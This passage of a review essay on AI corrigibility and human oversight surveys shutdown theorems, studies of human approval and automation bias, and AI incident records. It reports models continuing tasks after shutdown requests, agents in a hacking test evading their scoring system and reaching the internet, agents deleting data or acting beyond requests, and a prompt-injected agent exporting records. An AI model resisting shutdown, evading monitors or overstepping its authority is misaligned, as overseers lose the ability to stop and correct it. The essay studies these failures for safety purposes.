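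The proofs for both methods assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other and tries every action in every situation infinitely often. An agent that can permanently delete a customer's database meets neither condition. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly and which developers commonly use to train language models.

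### An obedient agent and a watchful person

In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability, a version of corrigibility that depends on the agent and the person together. It has three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent, including any agents it has created, always shuts down when the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue would be worse for them than stopping it. The agent must not undermine this, for example by deceiving them.
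- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline.

The third condition rules out an agent that makes itself so indispensable that even a watchful person would not dare to switch it off. Carey and Everitt proved that if all three conditions hold, the person does at least as well on average as the neutral baseline.

The overnight agent would fail these conditions even if its model obeyed every order, because nobody is awake to give one. An approver who misses a wrong account number also breaks the vigilance condition, even if the payments agent never disobeys.

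Carey and Everitt also considered agents that shut down whenever they should, whether or not anyone asks. Such an agent could manipulate its user and ignore instructions, yet still make the right decision because it had worked out what the user valued. But if the user later decided they just wanted the agent to obey, it might not do so. An obedient agent protects the user against such changes, as long as the user remains vigilant.

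None of the earlier methods that Carey and Everitt examined guarantees shutdown instructability without strong assumptions. Their own algorithm guarantees it if any behaviour open to the agent meets the three conditions, but checking two of them, vigilance and caution, exactly would require knowing what the person values. Developers who knew this could build an agent to pursue those values directly and would have much less need for instructions.

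### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley proved that the difficulty extends beyond agents that maximise a utility function. The first theorem concerns agents that meet six conditions, such as having consistent preferences and thinking at least one step ahead. Such an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the button pressed.

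An agent could avoid both by having no preference between shutting down and continuing, but the second theorem shows that this is rarely possible. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It could shut down early or late, after discovering zero to five facts, and it prefers more facts at either shutdown time. This gives 36 pairs of an early outcome and a late one. If the agent can rank every pair of outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent between the two outcomes in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

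The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to discover 101 later. Under Thornley's assumptions, it would then also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents, which are generally more useful, would give up more to prevent shutdown.

A solution must break at least one of the theorems' conditions, and Thornley found none that developers could clearly break while keeping the agent both useful and easy to shut down. For example, an agent trained to dislike interfering with its shutdown button might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or might interfere anyway when enough is at stake. Thornley was also exploring agents that cannot rank some pairs of outcomes.

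Thorstad doubts that the first theorem supports strong conclusions about catastrophe. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it has found but still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, an agent might prefer to continue until someone objects, and then prefer to stop. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can make agents perform much worse, so developers need to know how serious the problem is before they accept worse performance.

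### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five scores instead of one. In order of priority, they cover waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The scores' weights differ enough that success at the task cannot make up for a safety violation.

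For example, suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and task scores range from −1 to 1. Waiting for approval scores +1 and acting without it scores −1, a difference of 20 points after weighting. An agent could gain at most 19 points by acting without approval (12 for truthfulness, 5 for reversibility and 2 for the task), so waiting always scores higher.

Nayebi proved that in a single round, an agent that maximises this total waits for approval, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. Over many rounds, the chance of a violation stays below a calculable limit if the agent learns the scores accurately enough, plans well enough and passes the same values on to any agents it creates. In Thornley's terms, the agent is now averse to interfering with the button, not indifferent to it. The weights address the worry that this aversion might be too weak, but developers still have to teach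 the agent to recognise interference in unfamiliar situations.

The proof also requires the agent to give up decision authority, because any action without approval counts as a failure. It therefore covers an agent like the payments agent but not the repository agent, which edits files without asking.

Nayebi also proved that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. This matters most if an attacker has altered the agent. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but finding no violation in those steps doesn't rule out a later one.

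### Tests of shutdown on real models

Developers do not write a language model's goals as a formula, so these theorems cannot settle how it will respond to a stop order, and researchers have to test it. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned them that their next request for a problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer more problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

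The models' resistance to shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence about catastrophes. It was one study of one harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions came from one model. In a follow-up test at Google DeepMind, three leading models completely stopped resisting when researchers explained how or why to shut down, so the models may have misunderstood what they were supposed to do. This is a good reason not to infer a drive for self-preservation. But a user whose agent keeps deleting files has the same immediate problem whether the agent misunderstood the order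 to stop or resisted it.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in more varied situations. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work and observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from its authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of programming tasks, 3.6% in a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers.

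Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine, which accounted for 61% of the failures in the developer conversations. Models often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. One treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These explanations do not establish why the models acted as they did.

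Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In some, they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read, and the right response was to carry on with the task. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Genuine requests not followed, with signature check | Genuine requests not followed, without it | Fake requests that stopped the agent |
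|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to verify requests, a model that usually obeys its operator may also be easy for a stranger to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 96% of genuine requests but stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests but also ignored 23% of the genuine ones. With the signature check, Fable 5 followed every genuine request in these tasks. What looks like a model's disposition therefore depends partly on how it is deployed.

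Agents may still behave differently in real use than in these tests. A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, although outside judges found the tests based on developer conversations harder to recognise than the others. The researchers also did not run the commands the models issued in either collection of benchmark tasks.

### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They set up a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it, reached the open internet and tried to evade the automated system scoring them. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, concluded that the agents seemed to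 be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

Hugging Face did not need the agents' cooperation to end the intrusion, so this was not a case of agents refusing an order to stop. But the agents evaded the scoring system, which made it harder for people to notice what they were doing, and that is also a failure of corrigibility. An agent can therefore become harder to correct while pursuing an ordinary goal such as a good score, as the coffee argument predicts. A hacking test with reduced safeguards is a poor guide to how often this would happen in everyday use.

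### Why the evidence has to be renewed

Developers can set an agent's decision authority by design. If the bank's software blocks any transfer that a person has not approved, the payments agent has the same authority whichever model it uses, as long as the model cannot bypass the software. Developers can train a model to accept correction, but they need evidence about its behaviour to know whether the training worked.

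That evidence may not carry over to other tasks or to the next model. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to follow 0.9% of requests in the programming tasks and 11.7% in the command-line tasks. Grok 4 resisted shutdown in most runs of the maths experiment, while its successor Grok 4.6 was among the most compliant models in Biyani and colleagues' tests. The two tests are too different to measure how much the model changed, but they show why a result for one version should not stand in for the other. A company that replaces the model behind its repository agent can keep the same permissions, version history and stop controls, but it needs to test again whether the agent stops when told to.

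## Whether people notice failures and act in time

Even if an agent stops when told, someone has to notice the failure and tell it to stop. For over forty years, human-factors researchers have studied how well people supervise machines, at first in aircraft, power stations and cars and more recently with AI agents. In many experiments, people recover from failures less well when a machine does more of the task. Giving an agent more decision authority can therefore make it less correctable even if the stop control stays the same, because people take longer to notice a failure and decide what to do (*N* and *D* in the inequality *N* + *D* + *H* < *T*).

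### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator spends much of the time on the exhausting task of monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and gets little practice at the work itself. When the machine does fail, the operator has to take over in unusual conditions with skills that have declined. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training after automation than before.

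In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied a version of this problem that develops faster. They had participants make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a choice. They varied how much control participants had, then made the system fail. Participants with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what it implied, took longer to decide after the failure. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to a shift from active to passive thinking, since people process information less thoroughly when they watch a decision being made than when they make it themselves.

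The two explanations call for different remedies. Regular practice could restore a lost skill, but it would not help a skilled person who has stopped following the task. A developer who writes code every morning could still miss a mistake in code an agent wrote that afternoon, because the agent chose the approach.

### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments, including Endsley and Kiris's, in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, in tasks such as process control and aviation. The researchers expected more automation to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall.

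Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means a measure always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
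| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages show the direction of each effect but not its size, and results varied considerably between experiments. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The workload result was just short of statistical significance.

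Performance after a breakdown suffered most when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, the second and third of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages. Among six experiments that compared systems across these two stages, the correlation between automation and performance was +0.68 in routine operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure apparently comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown.

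If the boundary matters as much as these results suggest, an approval step only partly protects people from losing awareness. The payments agent selects the account and the amount, so the person approving the payment no longer chooses the action, even though no payment is made without their consent. Onnasch and her co-authors recommend that people stay involved in both choosing and carrying out actions wherever it is important that they can take over. They found no degree of automation low enough to provide the benefits without the drawbacks.

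### The dispute over realistic work

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and professionals may cope better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The operators checked the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. At some point a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse and had better situation awareness, as measured by the study.

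Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems. In related work, they adopted Perrow's view that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. If so, laboratory results for simple tasks may not predict how people perform in a power plant, and researchers would do better to derive design principles by studying complex work directly.

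Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who included three of the meta-analysis's four authors, defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, but the valve had failed while the procedure system kept working. A working procedure system could well help people deal with a broken valve. The awareness measure also tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values.

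Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt further out of the loop with more automation. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accepted that it is still unclear how far the effect applies to complex real work.

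The objection about the valve matters for AI agents because an agent can either cause a failure or help deal with one. If a cloud service breaks down and a reliable agent helps repair it, the nuclear study gives some reason to expect that more automation will do no harm. The study is much less reassuring about an agent that deletes the wrong database, because then the automation itself has failed.

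### Consent and exception

Researchers distinguish management by consent, in which a machine chooses an action but waits for approval before carrying it out, from management by exception, in which it carries out the action unless a person intervenes. These correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared these methods with manual control in 2002. Twelve participants each supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The computer's advice was always right for some participants and wrong 5% of the time for others. Participants performed clearly better with consent than with exception or manual control, but the effects on workload, awareness and trust depended on the other conditions.

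An experiment on weapon systems supports the same conclusion. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the weapon's release than when the system was fully automated. Making the final decision may have kept them more engaged, but the experiment did not include a veto window.

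Consent works less well if people cannot tell what they are agreeing to. In a study published in 2001, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. In each descent, either the instructions from air traffic control conflicted with another goal, or the aircraft's automation was about to carry them out inappropriately. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the automation and the difficulty of predicting what it would do next.

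### Automation bias

People may also stop checking because a machine is checking for them. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked participants to monitor a simulated flight, with or without a computer aid that usually warned them of problems. According to the commentary *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to warn them about, while those without it missed only 3%. Some participants also followed wrong advice from the aid, even though their other instruments were accurate and contradicted it.

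A person and an automated check are therefore not two independent safeguards. Suppose an aid misses 10% of problems and people catch everything it flags. If people missed 3% of the problems the aid overlooked, 0.3% of all problems would get through. If they miss 41% of them, 4.1% get through, which is more than the 3% people miss with no aid. At these rates, the aid helps only if it misses less than about 7% of problems.

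### Taking over a car

Researchers who study automated driving measure takeover time, which is how long a driver needs to resume control from the automated system. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of a little under three seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when they had already taken over once during the experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a task that made them look away from the road.

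Such averages probably overstate how well drivers respond in ordinary traffic, where a takeover may come after months without one. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers doing other tasks had worse situation awareness with automation than when driving manually. Highly automated cars give drivers more opportunity to do such tasks than adaptive cruise control, which only manages speed and distance and still requires them to watch the road. Evidence on partial automation is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not.

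A control that works quickly can be of little help if the person supervising the system doesn't use it. On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, using Autopilot, a partly automated system that required him to stay attentive. A truck turned across the highway, neither Autopilot nor Brown braked, and Brown died when the car passed under the trailer. The US road safety regulator estimated that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds before the crash.

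Brown could have overridden Autopilot at any moment by braking or steering. Drivers typically take over in under three seconds, which would have left him time to react, but he was not ready to take over. US accident investigators found that Autopilot had steered for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes. They blamed his inattention and over-reliance on the automation, as well as a design that let him disengage from driving for so long.

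### Approving what an agent does

Users of Claude Code also supervise less closely as they gain experience. At the time of Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, the agent asked before each action by default, but users could let it act without asking. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, an online wiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

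Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust. The pattern resembles a move from consent to exception, as users stop checking each step and intervene when something seems wrong. Experienced users also interrupt more often, but this is not evidence that they notice more failures, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, and the data do not include how many failures either group missed.

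Users who still get approval requests nearly always accept them. The acceptance rate was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Users may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, but plans are probably also more open to disagreement.

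Most requests are safe. In Anthropic's separate data from its public API, only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Even a careful reviewer would therefore approve nearly everything, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless. Researchers have to plant dangerous requests to find out who is paying attention.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

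Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful.

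Auto mode did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17%. When it missed one, it had usually identified the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

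Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but less conclusively. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the modes themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### When people review more carefully

People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and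 accessing private information.

The group that set rules blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Approving each action blocked 20 percentage points more, and the model's review blocked 14.5 points more. Participants who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each one, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They therefore still had to make most of their decisions during the day, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

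People who reviewed every action in Yan's study caught roughly 60% of the unwanted ones, while participants in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted and participants saw only 18, whereas Anthropic planted a single dangerous command in a session of mostly routine requests. The participants and tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains. But if rare failures are harder to catch, an approval step may become less effective as the agent improves and fails less often.

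Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who had each done at least ten such reviews. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the rise.

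Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. However, they did not measure code quality. The agents received updates during the study, and if their code improved, reviewers could reasonably have approved more of it with fewer comments.

### What a reviewer can see

A request can look harmless because the problem lies several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent, misled by instructions hidden in a supplier's note, copies the raw invoice data into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

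One study tested four ways of presenting such requests. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of the four and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
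| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Reorganising it may also have helped, but the range of plausible effects included zero. Reviewing more information also took longer. At these speeds, someone with 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on the fullest review, instead of 27 with the short descriptions, and might start to skip it. Even the exact command can fail to show a reviewer what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

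People may also be confident in work they have barely checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but violated a requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and, after seeing their results, in 18 of 35 in the second. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so activity on a screen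 is a poor measure of attention.

A visible failure made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that success was related to skill in the programming language, but not clearly to experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

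A clearer display does not necessarily help people judge an agent's work more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made while browsing the web. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than without it. In an earlier stage of the research, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

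Most of these studies were small and used artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same limitation in controlled research on AI oversight generally. Reports from real users are also limited, because people can report only the failures they noticed.

### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An approver has to follow the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee its side effects, usually while doing their own work. Repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention. Over time, people who delegate the work may lose the skill they need to judge it, and beginners may never develop that skill.

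They also describe a possible feedback loop in training. If developers train an agent to win users' approval, tired users will reward plans that are easy to approve. The agent may then learn to produce confident summaries that people can skim, which further reduces scrutiny. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval no longer depends on careful review.

The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the evidence for inattention during a task. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts, research on other uses of AI, and early findings that brain connectivity was lower in people who wrote essays with a language model. Such findings make it plausible that people who supervise agents lose skill, but a direct test would have to follow the same people over months. Dissanayake and colleagues' results show that skill matters for catching defects, but they don't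 show that using agents reduces skill.

Some critics expect people to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to authorise and keep track of. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but argue that tired people will not use them well. Hossain and colleagues' results support the case for better information, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it is enough.

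Mitchell and colleagues propose having people record their own view before they see the agent's, limiting approval requests to decisions that need human judgement, rotating reviewers and having staff regularly do the work without AI. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. These tests would measure attention directly, but they are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

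### Consequences for the two rankings

Based on the experiments, a ranking by decision authority can partly predict how well people will correct an agent. People tend to recover less well when a system that selects its own actions fails than when a system that only analyses information fails. Researchers still dispute how strong this tendency is in complex professional work.

An approval step is a less dependable sign of safety than its place on an authority scale suggests. If the payments agent's approver caught dangerous requests only as often as Anthropic's testers did, about 86 of every 100 wrong transfers would go through irreversibly. A more attentive approver with better information might stop most of them, but the agent would rank at the same level with either approver.

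A ranking by correctability has a similar problem if it only counts controls, because people must notice a failure before they can correct it. Brown's car had a working brake. Even a complete version history doesn't help a developer who never notices a defect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people handed over about 60% of the silent defects unfixed. A developer who did the same with the repository agent's code would leave those defects in the program, even though restoring the earlier code would take seconds.

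The two properties also affect each other, so a company that changes one cannot assume that the other stays the same. Suppose the company removes the approval step from the payments agent and adds a one-hour cancellation period. This gives the agent more authority and should also make it easier to correct. But staff who no longer handle each transfer may stop following the payments, and the hour could pass before anyone looks.

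To find out, the company could plant wrong account numbers in test transfers and count how many of those transfers staff cancel within the hour. It could run the same test on the approval step and compare the results. It could also plant defects in the repository agent's code and count how many of them the developers find before release. These tests measure the people together with the controls, whereas an autonomy level or a list of stop buttons describes only the system.

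## What incident records show about each ranking

Experiments on supervision rely mostly on staged failures, while public AI incident databases contain failures from real use. Two studies from late 2026 used these databases to compare systems with more and less autonomy. Neither graded systems by how easily people could have corrected them before they failed, because the databases do not record this. The studies can therefore test whether autonomy predicts failures that people could not halt or repair, but not whether a ranking by correctability would predict them better.

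### Twelve failure modes at two levels of autonomy

Wang and colleagues examined how breakdowns between people and agents change as the agents do more on their own. They used the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. Searches for agent products and related terms produced 950 candidates. After reading the source reports, the researchers removed 255 that did not involve a real agent, an actual failure or a problem in the agent's interaction with people, leaving 695 incidents. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include companion chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot.

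The researchers classed an incident as low autonomy if a person directed or took part in the work and was involved in each contribution the system made. They classed it as high autonomy if the system led the work and the person only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. They based the rating on the role people actually had when the failure arose. Two levels are coarse, but incident reports rarely describe details such as approval steps well enough to support finer ones. The payments agent and the repository agent could both count as high autonomy, because that level includes both approvers and observers.

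Two researchers derived the failure modes from the incidents. They described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen cases, grouped similar descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 modes. One incident can involve several modes. To test the definitions, they each coded the same 139 incidents. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the modes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They then divided the other 556 incidents between them.

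All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. High-autonomy incidents made up 35% of the collection, so if a mode is unrelated to autonomy, about 35% of its incidents should be high-autonomy.

| Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time to intervene | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Delegated authority extends too far | 44 | 28 | 64% |
| User cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 50% |
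| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | 48% |
| User cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 | 44% |
| Attempted stop or handover fails | 42 | 17 | 40% |
| Agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 91 | 35% |
| User does not know the agent's role, or that it is an AI | 88 | 25 | 28% |
| Error goes undetected | 152 | 38 | 25% |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 56 | 13 | 23% |
| Source of information is unclear | 224 | 40 | 18% |
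| Unhealthy dependence on the agent | 54 | 5 | 9% |
| All incidents | 695 | 242 | 35% |

High-autonomy and low-autonomy incidents differ most clearly in how much time people had to intervene. People had no real chance to stop the action in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and 1% of low-autonomy ones. The deletion at PocketOS is one example. In another, someone got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The agent did not have to wait for approval, and the firm's software logged the export only after the data had left.

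This result follows partly from how the categories are defined, because an agent that does not involve a person at each step necessarily gives people fewer chances to intervene. Although expected, the result still supports using decision authority to predict whether someone can block a particular action.

Failed stops and failed repairs are much less strongly related to autonomy. If autonomy made no difference, about 15 of the 42 incidents in each group would be at high autonomy. The actual numbers were 17 for failed stops and 20 for failed repairs, so coding a few incidents differently could remove most of the excess.

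Undetected errors were less common at high autonomy, perhaps because a wrong action often leaves an obvious trace, such as a missing file, while an invented reference looks like a real one. Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department contained fabricated references, which an outside academic noticed after publication. Agents can also make errors that are hard to see. Lovable's agent wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. The record contains only errors that someone eventually noticed, so it cannot show which kind of system has more hidden errors.

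### The same failure in a different form

Wang and colleagues' main finding is about the form of failures rather than their number. The problem is usually something the system wrote or said to a person at low autonomy, and more often something it did at high autonomy.

Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the false claims returned three days after their removal. Such claims can at least be corrected in principle, but if an agent deletes the only copy of a file, the file may be impossible to recover.

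Failed stops change in a similar way. Users of the companion chatbot Replika reported that it kept making sexual advances after they refused. At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot repeatedly sent technicians to places where they weren't needed while staff tried to stop it, and halting it would not have recalled the technicians already on the road.

An agent with more authority can also respond to a request for information by making a purchase. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent that could only report its findings would have returned a list. Actions like these can affect people who never used the agent and have no way to control it.

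Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form of a system's failures, but not whether they occur. This is true in the limited sense that all 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but it does not mean failures are equally frequent at both. A company could reduce an agent's authority, have far fewer failures and still eventually see every mode.

The researchers draw no conclusions about how common the failures are in practice, because nobody knows how much people used each kind of system. If high-autonomy systems accounted for 5% of all use, they had about ten times as many recorded incidents per use as the others, but if they accounted for 60%, they had about a third as many. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so some differences may come from newer products or changes in what journalists report rather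 than from autonomy.

### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez asked whether anything had interrupted the system in each of 1,213 incidents from a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database. The copy contained 1,480 incidents, but Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules, then removed another 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

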